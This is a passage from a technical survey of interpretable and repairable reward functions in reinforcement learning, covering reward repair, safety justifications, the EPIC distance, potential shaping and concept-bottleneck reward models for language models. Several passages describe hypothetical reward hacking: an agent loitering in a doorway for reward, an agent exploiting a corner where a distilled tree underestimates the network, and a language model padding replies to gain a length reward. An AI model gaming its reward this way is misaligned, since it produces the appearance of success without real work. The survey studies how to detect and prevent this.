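repaired reward = original reward + g

The algorithm trains an agent on the current reward and pairs the agent's trajectories with those of a reference policy, such as a simple imitation of human drivers. These pairs can reveal behaviour whose reward is too high. After each batch of labels, the algorithm refits g and retrains the agent.

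A label alone does not determine the correction. In one of the paper's test environments, autonomous vehicles earn reward for the average speed of traffic, and they learn to block a slip road so that other cars can't join the highway. Suppose blocking has a return of 5, letting cars merge has 3, and a person prefers merging. Adding 3 to merging or subtracting 3 from blocking would correct the order equally well. The algorithm favours subtraction by adding two penalties to the usual preference loss:

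- For pairs that the original reward ranks correctly, it penalises any correction to either trajectory.
- For pairs that the original reward ranks incorrectly, it penalises any correction to the preferred trajectory.

The two penalties are based on the view that harmful errors usually come from rewarding bad behaviour too much. Without them, the repaired rewards also overrated the reference policy's mediocre actions. The algorithm gradually reduces the penalties, so it can still raise a reward that was too low.

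In four simulated environments, the method matched or outperformed every alternative by the end of the label budget, and its agents did better than the reference policies. One alternative, Residual Reward Modeling (Cao et al., 2025), also learns an additive correction, but it uses the ordinary preference loss and chooses queries by uncertainty. All the labels were simulated, and each result is an average over only three runs.

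The original rewards in these tests were hand-written functions. The method could be applied to a learned tree, but the neural network would make the result harder to read. A designer would have to inspect the tree and the correction together, because g could cancel a sensible rule in the tree. A small second tree for g might avoid this, though the paper does not test it.

### Asking people for reasons

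A preference label doesn't show why a person chose one trajectory over another. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) also ask for the reason. Their method, DROPJ, learns a reward for driving a simulated car around a track without touching the grass.

First, they use 600 recorded drives to train a world model, a neural network that predicts what the car's camera will show after each action. A person then drives for about five minutes inside the world model, where mistakes do no damage, including onto the grass. The program cuts this simulated driving into clips of 20 steps and shows them in pairs.

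For each pair, the person says whether each clip is safe. If both are safe, the person also says which is better. The answers become labels for the first clip:

| Answer | Label |
|---|---|
| Only the first clip is safe | 1 |
| Both are safe and the first is better | 0.75 |
| Both are unsafe, or both are safe and equally good | 0.5 |
| Both are safe and the second is better | 0.25 |
| Only the second clip is safe | 0 |

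A neural network reward model is then trained on these labels with the Bradley-Terry loss. For a label μ, the loss is lowest when the gap between the two clips' predicted returns is ln(μ / (1 − μ)). A label of 0.75 therefore gives a target gap of about 1.1, while a label of 1 has no finite target and keeps pushing the returns apart. When the predicted returns are equal, the gradient for a label of 1 is also twice as large as for a label of 0.75. This argument concerns the strength of the training signal and does not guarantee safe behaviour, although Kazantzidis and colleagues present it as a proof that the reward prioritises safety.

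Giving reasons added little work over 500 queries. Each answer took 7.9 seconds on average, compared with 7.4 for preferences that allowed ties, which raised the total from about 62 to 66 minutes. Over ten test drives, the car spent significantly less time on the grass than with preferences alone. It also slowed down for turns and covered less of the track, so its return was significantly lower than with preferences that allowed ties.

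Wrong answers about unsafe clips harmed DROPJ more than wrong answers about safe ones. When Kazantzidis and colleagues corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs in which both clips were safe, DROPJ's performance fell only slightly, while the methods without reasons did much worse. When they corrupted answers about unsafe clips, DROPJ was somewhat robust up to 10% and broke down after 15%. A second person then labelled the same 600 pairs. Where both people gave an answer, they disagreed on 2% of the pairs with an unsafe clip and on 23% of the others. The reward trained on the second person's answers performed about as well as the one trained on the first person's.

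A harder version of the task added potholes and other cars, with a separate reason and label strength for each hazard. Changing the strengths could shift the car's priorities, but when Kazantzidis and colleagues lowered the strength for collisions from 1 to 0.98, the car also hit slightly more potholes, because collisions pushed it into them. A designer who adjusts one strength should therefore check how the car handles the other hazards too.

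These reasons change how strongly a label counts but do not specify which feature the algorithm should use, so the reward can still learn the wrong cue. The car still drove well when the researchers changed the colour of either the grass or the road, but much worse when they changed both. They think the reward had learned to associate grey with the road and green with the grass.

The same labels could train a reward tree. Under Thurstone's model with labels capped at 0.9, an unsafe clip would imply a gap of 1.28 and an ordinary preference a gap of 0.67, so safety would count for about twice as much. A tree could also use reasons more directly if people named the relevant features and the algorithm tested only those. In RoboCar, this might have excluded the rule about the corridor. It would not have helped the feeding robot of Tien and colleagues, because its reward misused a relevant feature.

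### New comparisons and new starting points

A repair usually corrects the examples that prompted it, so the designer has to test it on others. One set of new comparisons should cover the repaired fault, and another should consist of random pairs from the new agent's trajectories, in case the repair has caused an error elsewhere. The fitting algorithm must not use either set. If the designer uses a set to choose between several repairs, they need fresh comparisons to test the one they choose.

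A small set of new labels can miss rare errors. If the repaired reward predicts all 30 new labels correctly, the true error rate could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence.

New comparisons also can't test situations that the agent never enters. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three places. A person prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B third. The agent goes to A, so its behaviour looks right. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent will go to C, the person's last choice.

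*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) reports a similar problem in small grid worlds. A learned reward closely matched the true reward in the training environment but gave substantially different values in a second environment. Agents trained on the learned reward still earned almost the same true return as agents trained on the true reward in both environments. The paper also describes a third environment with an object that destroys the goal, where the learned reward would lead the agent to that object, resulting in a true return of zero.

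The designer should therefore start some test episodes outside the training range, as Kalra and Brown did when they placed the CartPole cart at the edge of its track. The designer can use the rules to choose where these episodes start. If a leaf has no upper limit on speed, the test should include high speeds. If a repair moved a boundary, some episodes should begin on each side of it.

### Training a new agent from scratch

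An agent that trained while its reward was changing may behave well for reasons the final reward does not capture, such as a good habit it learned from an earlier version and kept. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) found that some learned rewards could not train a new agent from scratch, and that the severity of the problem could depend on the design of the reward model and the mix of trajectories.

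Gleave and colleagues measured large failures of this kind in a maze. They learned two rewards with an adversarial method that trains a policy alongside the reward. The policies trained this way had average true returns of −5.4 and −5.1, about as good as the −5.2 of an agent trained on the true reward. New agents trained on the finished rewards averaged only −27.3 and −30.7.

The second FoodLava and LunarLander runs did not include this check, because their agents had trained throughout the labelling period. Their good performance shows that the whole process worked, but not that a new agent could learn from the final trees. The designer should train several new agents with different random seeds, and train some for longer than usual to see whether performance declines. When *Repairing Reward Functions* did this, new agents learned reliably from the repaired rewards. Longer training maintained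 or improved performance in the traffic and pandemic simulations but eventually worsened it in the glucose simulation.

If a new agent fails, the learned reward may still be right, so the designer should first compare the returns it assigns to the failed trajectory and to a successful one.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Researchers can also compare a repaired reward with a known true reward directly, without training an agent. But reward functions with different values can have the same best policies. Multiplying every reward by 2 leaves the best policies unchanged, and so does potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ assigns a number to each state and γ is the discount factor. The added amounts largely cancel over a trajectory, because the agent gains Φ on entering a state and loses it on leaving.

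Gleave and colleagues' Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, ignores both kinds of difference. It first converts each reward R to a standard form that removes shaping:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. The second step calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sample of transitions, and converts it to a distance:

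EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

If a reward depends only on the current state, as it does in all the trees that Bewley and Lecue fitted to people's labels, the standard form reduces to γ times the difference between R(s′) and the average reward. EPIC then depends only on how the two rewards correlate over the sampled next states. In the example with three places, suppose the true rewards for A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and the learned ones are 2, 0 and 1. If the sample contains each place equally often, ρ is 0.5 and the distance is 0.5. If it never contains C, ρ is 1 and the distance is 0, even though the learned reward wrongly ranks C above B.

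Gleave and colleagues demonstrated the same weakness with Mirage, a reward they designed to fool such measures. It matches the true reward except near one remote spot, where it pays more than the goal does. They calculated distances on transitions from random actions, from an expert and from a mixture of the two, and trained agents in the original maze and in one with the wall moved:

| Reward | Distance: random actions | Distance: expert | Distance: mixture | True return: original maze | True return: changed maze |
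|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the learned rewards, a small distance predicted good performance in both mazes. Mirage looked almost perfect on the expert's transitions because the expert rarely went near the remote spot. The mixture reached more of the maze and exposed the error.

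Gleave and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much return an agent can lose by following the wrong reward:

loss ≤ 16K‖R‖ × EPIC distance / (1 − γ)

‖R‖ measures the size of the true rewards, and K is large if the sample underrepresents transitions that the best policies use. The limit can be too loose to be useful. With γ = 0.99, K = 1 and ‖R‖ = 1, a distance of 0.01 allows a loss of 16, and a distance of 0.1 allows a loss of 160. For comparison, earning a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a discounted return of 100.

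*STARC* (2023) proves that no measure of EPIC's type is sound under a stricter definition, which requires a small distance to guarantee a small loss relative to the range of possible returns. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) points out that an exact calculation requires the reward for every transition, which is feasible only in small environments, so larger ones need an approximation from samples.

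People's true objectives rarely exist as a formula, so most designers can't calculate the distance to the true reward. They can still calculate the distance between the trees before and after a repair, separately for the faulty region and for the rest of the tree. A large change outside the faulty region would show the designer which other rules to reread.

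## How far a readable reward can be trusted

The strongest claim for readable rewards is that reading the objective reveals errors that watching the agent does not. The CartPole tree supports this, since its agents balanced the pole well from the usual starting positions even though the tree had no rule for the limits of the track. Kalra and Brown argue that with an opaque reward, a designer has to complete reinforcement learning before judging whether the reward matches what people want. Jenner and Gleave (2022) point out in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* that even then, when an agent behaves badly, it is unclear whether the reward or the training is at fault.

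But a reader can predict an agent's behaviour from a rule only if the labels determine the reward, the agent learns to pursue that reward, and the reader understands what it implies.

### Adding a constant to every step

If a designer adds 2 to the reward in every leaf of a tree, the return of every 20-step trajectory rises by 40, so the gap between any two of them stays the same. Comparisons between trajectories of equal length therefore can't show whether the original tree or the altered one is right.

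The two trees can still produce opposite behaviour if an episode can end early. Say a spacecraft gets −1 per step and landing ends the episode. The return is −50 for landing after 50 steps and −200 for hovering for the full 200, so the agent learns to land. Adding 2 to each step's reward changes these returns to +50 and +200, so the agent learns to hover. Bewley and colleagues chose the sign of their rewards by hand for this reason.

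A comparison between trajectories of different lengths can rule out the second tree, because a person who prefers the 50-step landing contradicts it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses how much unlimited comparisons can determine about a reward. If people compare all possible fragments of trajectories, including single steps and empty fragments, and their answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, the labels determine the reward of every transition that can occur. The labels determine less if people compare only complete trajectories from the usual starting states.

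Under the Bradley-Terry model, people comparing two trajectories make fewer mistakes when the gap between the returns is larger, so the size of the gap can be inferred from the error rate. Someone who never made mistakes would give the same answer whether the gap was large or small. But this inference requires the noise to have exactly the form the model assumes and the number of labels to be infinite, and real projects can't guarantee either.

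### Two rewards that look different

Complete trajectories also leave room for potential shaping, which the EPIC distance removes before it compares two rewards. A robot that is either at its charging dock or away from it shows why this matters to a reader. Here are two rewards for its four possible moves:

| Move | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay away | 0 | 0 |
| Drive to the dock | 1 | 10 |
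| Stay at the dock | 1 | 0 |
| Leave the dock | 0 | −10 |

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the best policy under both rewards is to drive to the dock and stay, although the first seems to reward being at the dock and the second seems to reward arriving there. Someone reading the second reward might wrongly worry that the robot has no reason to stay. Starting from away, the best policy has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 under the first reward and 10 + 0 + 0 + … = 10 under the second. Under both rewards, driving back and forth has a return of 5.3 and never going has a return of 0.

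The second reward equals the first plus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where the potential Φ is 0 away from the dock and 10 at the dock. Driving to the dock adds 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, staying there adds 9 − 10 = −1, and leaving adds 0 − 10 = −10. Over a whole trajectory, the discounted additions are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every term cancels except the one for the starting state, which the agent can't change. Shaping therefore shifts the returns of all policies by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking.

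Muslimani and colleagues prove that this guarantee holds only when the trajectories have the same distribution of starting states. A robot that starts at the dock and stays there has a return of 10 under the first reward and 0 under the second. The first reward ranks it above a robot that starts away from the dock and drives back and forth, while the second ranks it below. Labels on pairs with different starting points can therefore distinguish rewards that look equivalent when every trajectory starts from the same point.

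Adding a constant to the spacecraft's reward is closely related to shaping. In a task that never ends, adding c to every step is the same as shaping with the constant potential −c / (1 − γ). But Skalse and colleagues' definition requires the potential to be 0 wherever an episode ends. With c = 2 and γ = 0.99, the potential before landing is −200, so an equivalent reward would have to add 200 on the landing step instead of 2. The extra 198 makes up for the reward the spacecraft can no longer collect after landing.

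A tree that tests only the robot's current position has one value for the dock, so it can't represent the second reward. The ambiguity returns when a tree tests how something is changing, as the Chase tree did with closing speed. A reward proportional to the reduction in distance cancels out, apart from discounting, when the jet moves away and comes back. A leaf instead gives a fixed amount however far the jet moves, so the reader can't assume that such a rule is harmless shaping. If every step closer earned 1 and every step away earned −1, a jet that approached in ten small steps and retreated in one large one would gain 9 each time without ending up any closer.

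### Simplifying a reward before reading it

To address this ambiguity, Jenner and Gleave search the equivalent versions of a reward for the one that is easiest to read. They adjust the potential Φ to minimise a measure of complexity, using a neural network in larger environments. One measure is the average absolute size of the reward, which favours values near zero. Another is the average change from one step to the next, which favours smooth curves.

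In the dock example, with the four moves weighted equally, the average absolute size is 0.5 for the first reward and 5 for the second. The lowest average that any potential can achieve is 0.26. Minimizing from either table produces the same third reward, which gives 0.53 for staying at the dock, −0.53 for staying away and 0 for moving, so two readers who began with different tables would see that they had the same objective.

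Jenner and Gleave took a reward of 1 at the goal of a 10-by-10 grid and disguised it with several kinds of shaping, one of them random. Their method recovered something close to the original. It helped much less with rewards learned from simulated comparisons in the same grid, which still looked very noisy afterwards. This suggests that the learned rewards contained real errors, since shaping alone could not explain the noise. On mountain car, where a car has to climb a hill, the method made the learned rewards considerably simpler but again left noise that probably reflected real errors.

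Simplifying a reward through shaping preserves the best policy but can make that policy easier or harder for a training algorithm to find. An agent trained on the original reward may therefore behave differently from one trained on the simplified version that the reader approved.

### Small rewards that take over

Readers can also misjudge a reward whose values are unambiguous. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) concludes that even slightly confusing a means with the goal can cause severe misalignment.

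Suppose a delivery robot earns a reward of 1 per parcel, and each delivery takes ten steps, one of them in a doorway. Successful trajectories all use the doorway, so the learned reward also gives 0.2 for every step spent there. Waiting in the doorway then earns 0.2 per step and delivers nothing, while delivering earns 1.2 in ten steps, or 0.12 per step. A reader could miss this problem because 0.2 looks small beside the reward for a parcel.

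*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* identifies two properties that make an environment vulnerable. The agent can't often visit the states with high reward, and it can often visit states that are valuable for what they lead to but whose own true reward is well below average. The doorway example has both properties. A reader should therefore compare how much reward the agent can earn *per step* by repeating each behaviour, as well as the values in the leaves. A small tree makes that calculation possible, but only for behaviours the reader thinks to check, such as waiting in the doorway.

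### A correct reward and a wrong goal

Training may also produce the wrong policy from a correct reward, as in the CoinRun example of goal misgeneralisation. Collecting the coin and going to the end of the level earn the same reward in every training level, so training on those levels gives the agent no reason to prefer the coin.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from goal misspecification, in which the reward itself is wrong, and notes that an agent can have both problems. A readable reward can expose only misspecification. A designer can look for misgeneralisation by moving the coin and watching the agent, or by making the policy readable.

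A policy tree has actions in its leaves instead of rewards. If the CoinRun agent used a policy tree with no test that depended on the coin, a reader could tell that it was not looking for the coin. Delfosse et al. (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents whose decisions pass through concepts that people can read. Inspecting these agents revealed a previously unknown misalignment in the video game Pong, which the researchers then fixed.

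*Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses preference labels to choose among policy trees. Its algorithm, PASTEL, trains an expert by ordinary reinforcement learning and generates an initial set of trees from it. It then describes each tree by attributes such as size, performance or fairness, and learns from the user's comparisons how much weight they give to each. In the paper's example, a loan-approval policy has weights of 0.3 on the approval rate and 0.8 on fairness, so a reader can see that the lender puts fairness first. After each comparison, an evolutionary algorithm mutates and recombines the trees to find ones that better fit the estimated weights. Before choosing the next comparison, PASTEL discards any tree that another tree matches or beats on every attribute, because an obvious choice would reveal little about the user's priorities.

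*Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences* reports that PASTEL's trees matched the preferences substantially better than trees from two alternatives, VIPER and RDPS, on the CartPole and PotholeWorld tasks, and that PASTEL needed fewer queries. The preferences were synthetic, so the experiments don't show whether people could judge the trees.

A policy tree shows what the agent will do in a given state, including habits that the reward doesn't require, but it doesn't show what those actions are meant to achieve. The outcome of 200 actions can be difficult to work out. A reward tree shows the objective directly, and a designer can use it to train a new agent if the robot or the maze changes. PASTEL still needs a good reward because its expert trains on one. If that reward is wrong, the first trees can have the same error, and the comparisons will correct it only if one of the attributes measures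 it.

Making a policy readable can also reduce its performance. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, trained about 40,000 small policies to imitate neural networks. The methods that worked best repeatedly ran the small policy, recorded what the network would have done in each state, and refitted the small policy to all the records so far. The small policies almost always matched the networks on simple control tasks, but on average they fell short on simulated robots and Atari games. The Atari policies fell short even though they had the advantage of receiving lists of objects instead of pixels.

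### What readers understand

Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, set out a way to test whether people understand a reward. They distinguish explanations that show features and weights from explanations that show behaviour, such as the best and worst trajectories. Their four tests ask a person to:

- describe how the robot makes decisions
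- pick the robot's features from a list and give them weights
- choose the trajectory that the robot's reward ranks highest
- demonstrate the best behaviour under that reward

The demonstration's score is 1 − (R_best − R_person) / R_best, so a demonstration with a reward of 8 scores 0.8 when the best reward is 10.

*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) reports experiments in which participants understood the reward less well and had a higher workload as the number of features grew. Showing them the reward directly was effective at every level of complexity, which is good evidence for readable rewards. Grouping features into broader concepts was the next most effective approach, and it reduced workload when the reward was complex.

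Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, found that agreement between a person and an agent about a reward has two components: how closely their features and weights match, and how closely their policies match. Someone might therefore know every weight and still be wrong about the agent's behaviour, which is what a designer most needs to predict.

In a user study by Muslimani and colleagues, eleven reinforcement learning practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions for an agent in a four-by-four grid. The agent has to avoid hunger, but it can't eat while it is thirsty. Participants saw a domain expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, with videos, and had to pick the reward that best reflected it. A choice counted as successful if agents trained on that reward outperformed agents trained on the other one.

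When participants saw only the two reward functions and the ranking, they succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. More than half of them did no better than chance, even though they were specialists and the rewards were simple weighted sums. Three made no mistakes with the reward alone, so some people can read a reward this way, but a designer shouldn't assume that a small formula will be enough. When the program also showed how closely each reward agreed with the expert's ranking, measured by Kendall's tau-b, success rose to 93%, and adding a plot of the rankings gave 95%. However, someone has to rank the trajectories before the agreement score can be calculated, and the study did not count that work.

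No study seems to have planted errors in reward trees and counted how many readers found them. The nearest recent test is by Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained agents with four different rewards in the video game Ms. Pacman: for eating dots, for eating energy pills and ghosts, for surviving, and for losing a life quickly. They then showed 100 people recruited online an explanation of one agent's decisions and asked which goal it had:

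| What participants saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| A video of the agent acting from a similar situation in its training | 53.0% |
| A description and chart of the rewards it expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| A description of its next action | 28.7% |
| A saliency map of what influenced its next action | 22.5% |

The expected rewards helped mainly with the agent whose goal was to lose a life. Participants identified that goal 50.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so participants only had to notice the sign. Participants were overconfident, and when they were given descriptions of the next action, those who felt more confident were right less often.

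Video did better in the study by Towers and colleagues, which is some evidence against the claim that reading the objective reveals more than watching the agent. But participants saw predicted reward values, not the rules that produce them, so the study did not directly test readable rewards. A direct test could remove a rule or move a threshold in half of a set of trees, then ask readers which trees are faulty, giving them only a description of the task. The other half should be sound, because otherwise a reader could get a perfect score by rejecting every tree.

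Giving people more explanation does not always help. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), 124 non-experts studied an agent in a strategy game. They saw a saliency map, bars showing the types of reward the agent expected, both, or neither. Only the combination significantly improved their understanding. In the journal version, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues add that the combination demanded disproportionate mental effort. In some situations, people who saw both predicted the agent's next action worse than every other group.

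### Explaining an opaque reward afterwards

A designer can also train on a neural network reward and explain it later. A saliency map marks the inputs to which the reward is most sensitive. A counterfactual test changes something in the state, such as the position of the goal, and shows how the reward changes. Distillation fits a simple model, such as a tree, to the network's outputs.

Tien and colleagues' feeding robot shows how much the choice of input matters. In the simplified version, the good reward and the learned one are equal when the spoon is in front of the patient's face, so their saliency maps there are identical. A counterfactual input with the spoon behind the mouth exposes the error, but only if the designer thinks to try it. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* combined saliency maps with hand-made counterfactual inputs, and Jenner and Gleave note that the paper found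 these methods helpful but significantly limited.

Distillation gives the reader a complete set of rules, but they may not be the rules that the agent optimises. For example, a distilled tree might match the reward network exactly on 9,990 of 10,000 recorded steps. On the other ten, all in one corner, the network gives a reward of 5 and the tree gives 0.1. The average error is only about 0.005 per step, but an agent trained on the network can increase its reward by finding that corner and staying there. Over 200 steps it would collect 1,000, while the tree predicts 20. Reinforcement learning searches for high rewards, so it will tend to find the places where an explanation misses them.

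The case for using a network as the reward is performance and scale. As the aircraft and Atari results showed, agents usually do better with a network reward, and a network can learn from images without hand-made features. The explanation methods also work on rewards that already exist. Jenner and Gleave's method, for instance, only needs to be able to calculate the reward of a transition, however complex the reward function is.

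A designer can train the agent on the distilled tree instead of the network, so that the explanation again describes the objective the agent optimises, though the agent will perform somewhat worse. The network would also give the tree a separate target for every step, in place of the equal shares that Bewley and Lecue use. Those targets could still be wrong, because preference labels constrain only the network's totals. Where the input is an image and no tree performs well enough, the designer has to rely on the network and should concentrate on testing it with counterfactual inputs, especially in situations that the recorded trajectories do not cover.

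## Readable reward models for language models

When the agent is a language model, the trajectory is a prompt and a reply, and the reward function usually gives the whole reply one score. The reward trees for aircraft could test distance and altitude because the simulator measured them. A program can measure a few features of a reply, such as its length or number of headings, but these don't determine whether the reply is correct.

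Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, tried adding such measurements to ten language models that they trained as reward models. They supplied the length of the reply, a toxicity score, a sign of whether the reply refuses the request, and its similarity to the prompt. Without these, every model scored below 0.74 on AUC, a measure of ranking accuracy on which guessing scores 0.5. With them, the best model reached 0.84. The reward had the form

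r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + φ · f(x, y) + interaction terms

where x is the prompt, y is the reply, f contains the four measurements and h is the network's internal summary of the text. A reader can look up the weight on length in φ. But h can also carry information about length, so a designer who sets that weight to zero may still have a model that rewards long replies.

Designers who want the whole reward to be readable need other components. They can name qualities such as correctness and train a network to score each one. They can write a rubric, a checklist of what a good reply should contain, and have a language model mark each item. Or they can search a trained network for directions or modules that respond to something recognisable, and name them afterwards. The last step is often still a weighted sum, but its inputs now come from networks that people cannot read directly.

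### A reply that wins on length

Suppose someone asks at what temperature water boils at sea level. Reply A is one correct sentence. Reply B is five paragraphs about boiling and gives the answer as 90 °C. A reward function scores both replies from 0 to 5 on correctness and on length. The weight on correctness is always 1, and the designer tries three weights on length:

| | Correctness | Length | Reward, length weight 1 | Reward, length weight 0.5 | Reward, length weight 0 |
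|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 5 | 1 | 6 | 5.5 | 5 |
| Reply B | 2 | 5 | 7 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Predicted preference for A | | | 27% | 73% | 95% |

With equal weights, the wrong answer wins because it is long. Any length weight below 0.75 reverses the order.

Reversing the order does not remove the incentive to write long replies, which remains until the length weight reaches zero. With a weight of 0.5, a language model that pads reply A to the length of reply B raises its reward from 5.5 to 7.5, at least as much as it would gain from two extra points of correctness.

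A negative weight on length can give worse answers a higher reward on other prompts. If someone asks how to change a tyre, full instructions might score 5 for correctness and 4 for length, while one vague sentence scores 4 and 1. With a weight of 1 on correctness and −0.5 on length, the instructions get 3 and the vague sentence gets 3.5. The right weight on length therefore depends on the prompt.

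A rubric can deal with this by using different items for different prompts. For the boiling question, it might give five points for "100 °C" and nothing for further detail. For the tyre, it might give a point for loosening the nuts before raising the car. A reader can check the items and points but has to trust the language model that does the marking. A long reply also has more chances to mention something that earns a point.

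### The concept-bottleneck reward model

Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, use the same qualities for every prompt but let the weights change. Their reward is

r(x, y) = w₁(x) c₁(x, y) + w₂(x) c₂(x, y) + … + w₁₀(x) c₁₀(x, y)

Each c is the reply's score on one of ten concepts: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. The language model Llama 2 turns the prompt and reply into a list of numbers, and a small network uses that list to predict the ten scores. Another small network predicts the weights from the prompt alone. The concepts form a bottleneck because the reply can affect the reward only through its ten scores.

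The network predicts a mean and a variance for each score. When the model compares two replies, it subtracts the means and adds the variances. If reply A's correctness score has a mean of 5 and a variance of 0.5, and reply B's has a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.7, the difference between the two scores has a mean of 3 and a variance of 1.2.

Training requires both preference labels and concept labels. A concept label records which of two replies is better on one concept, such as readability. By default, training weights errors on both kinds of label equally.

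When the weights depend on the prompt, verbosity can lower the score of a reply about boiling water and raise the score of one about tyres. But the reader no longer has a single table of weights to check, and can inspect the weights only for the prompts they think to try.

### Choosing which concept labels to collect

Laguna and colleagues tested the model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 prompts with four replies each. Four replies form six pairs, so labelling every pair on ten concepts would take 60 answers per prompt, or 3.8 million in total. A designer with a smaller budget has to choose both the pairs and the concepts to ask about. Laguna and colleagues compared four rules for choosing:

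- **Random:** Pick a pair and a concept by chance.
- **Concept variance:** Pick the pair and concept whose predicted gap has the highest variance.
- **Influence:** Pick the concept that would change the difference in reward most if the program fixed its score, with a small bonus for variance.
- **Information gain:** Use the formula for active querying given earlier, where p is now the probability that the first reply is better on the concept.

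(The paper prints the two terms of the information gain in reverse order. Maximising that version would select the least informative labels, so it is presumably a misprint.)

For example, suppose plausible versions of the model differ on which reply is more correct, but all give even odds on which is more verbose. Asking about correctness then gives more information gain. The variance rule might still select verbosity if the predicted verbosity scores are noisy.

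In the experiment, concept accuracy rose fastest with information gain and second fastest with the influence rule. The variance rule made little difference. Preference accuracy was about the same under all four rules.

Some of these models had learned their concepts less well than others but predicted preferences just as accurately. Checking a reward only against preference labels can therefore miss poorly learned concepts. A designer also needs separate concept labels to find out whether each named score measures the concept it is named after.

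The experiment can't show that ten concepts are enough to capture what people want. GPT-4o, a language model, supplied all the concept labels. Laguna and colleagues then calculated the overall preference labels as a linear combination of the same ten concepts, so those concepts captured the true objective by construction. A person may also care about something not on the list. They also did not train a language model with the finished reward.

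Laguna and colleagues designed their model partly in response to ArmoRM, a 2024 reward model that also scores several named objectives and mixes them with weights that depend on the prompt. They object that ArmoRM repeats some concept definitions, labels different concepts in different datasets, and assumes that all concept labels are available. They add that its underlying language model had already been trained on the same preference data, and that nobody had tested the concept scores separately.

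### Whether "helpfulness" measures helpfulness

In this model, the helpfulness score predicts which reply GPT-4o would call more helpful. It doesn't measure whether the reply helped anyone. If GPT-4o tends to find long replies more helpful, the score will include some credit for length.

This can undo a correction elsewhere in the reward. Suppose the designer of the boiling-water reward sets the weight on length to zero and adds helpfulness with a weight of 2. The judge scores helpfulness as 2 for reply A, the short one, and 4 for reply B, the long one. Reply A now gets 5 + 4 = 9 and reply B gets 2 + 8 = 10, so the wrong answer wins again, although the table shows no weight on length.

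The concepts also overlap. The same reply will often score best on correctness, truthfulness and honesty, so different sets of weights can predict almost the same preferences. As with the Roadworld drivers, a low weight on honesty therefore may not mean that honesty matters little.

Information outside the named concepts can also leak into their scores during training. Suppose the preference labels favour replies with bullet points and no concept covers formatting. The training algorithm can reduce the preference error by slightly raising the coherence score of every reply with bullet points. The concept labels record only which reply is more coherent, so the size of the gap can change without contradicting them. One of the bottleneck's ten named scores, coherence, then also carries information about formatting. Fitting the concept scores first and freezing them would remove this incentive,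 but any bias in the judge's labels would remain.

Laguna and colleagues found another kind of leakage in the underlying language model. They used Llama 2 because it predates UltraFeedback. When they switched to a version of Llama 3, which was probably trained on the dataset, the model's internal representations already correlated strongly with the concepts. Extra concept labels then brought little or no improvement, so they could not use that model to test how well the labelling rules worked.

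A designer can test a concept by editing a reply. If adding a paragraph of repetition raises the helpfulness score, the score partly measures length.

### Features found inside a network

A sparse autoencoder finds features in a language model, so researchers don't have to choose concepts in advance. It rewrites the model's internal activity as a long list of numbers, almost all of which are zero for any one text. Each number stands for one feature, which researchers hope responds to a single recognisable thing.

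Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward called SARM from such features:

r(x, y) = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_M w_M

Here z_i is the strength of feature i in the reply and w_i is its learned weight. They first trained the autoencoder on 50 million sequences of web text, using activity from halfway up the language model. They then froze its encoder and trained the weights, along with the lower half of the language model, on preference labels. Finally, GPT-4o wrote a description of each feature based on texts that activated it. One feature, with a weight of +0.0008, responded to calculations and programming, and another responded to ethical considerations.

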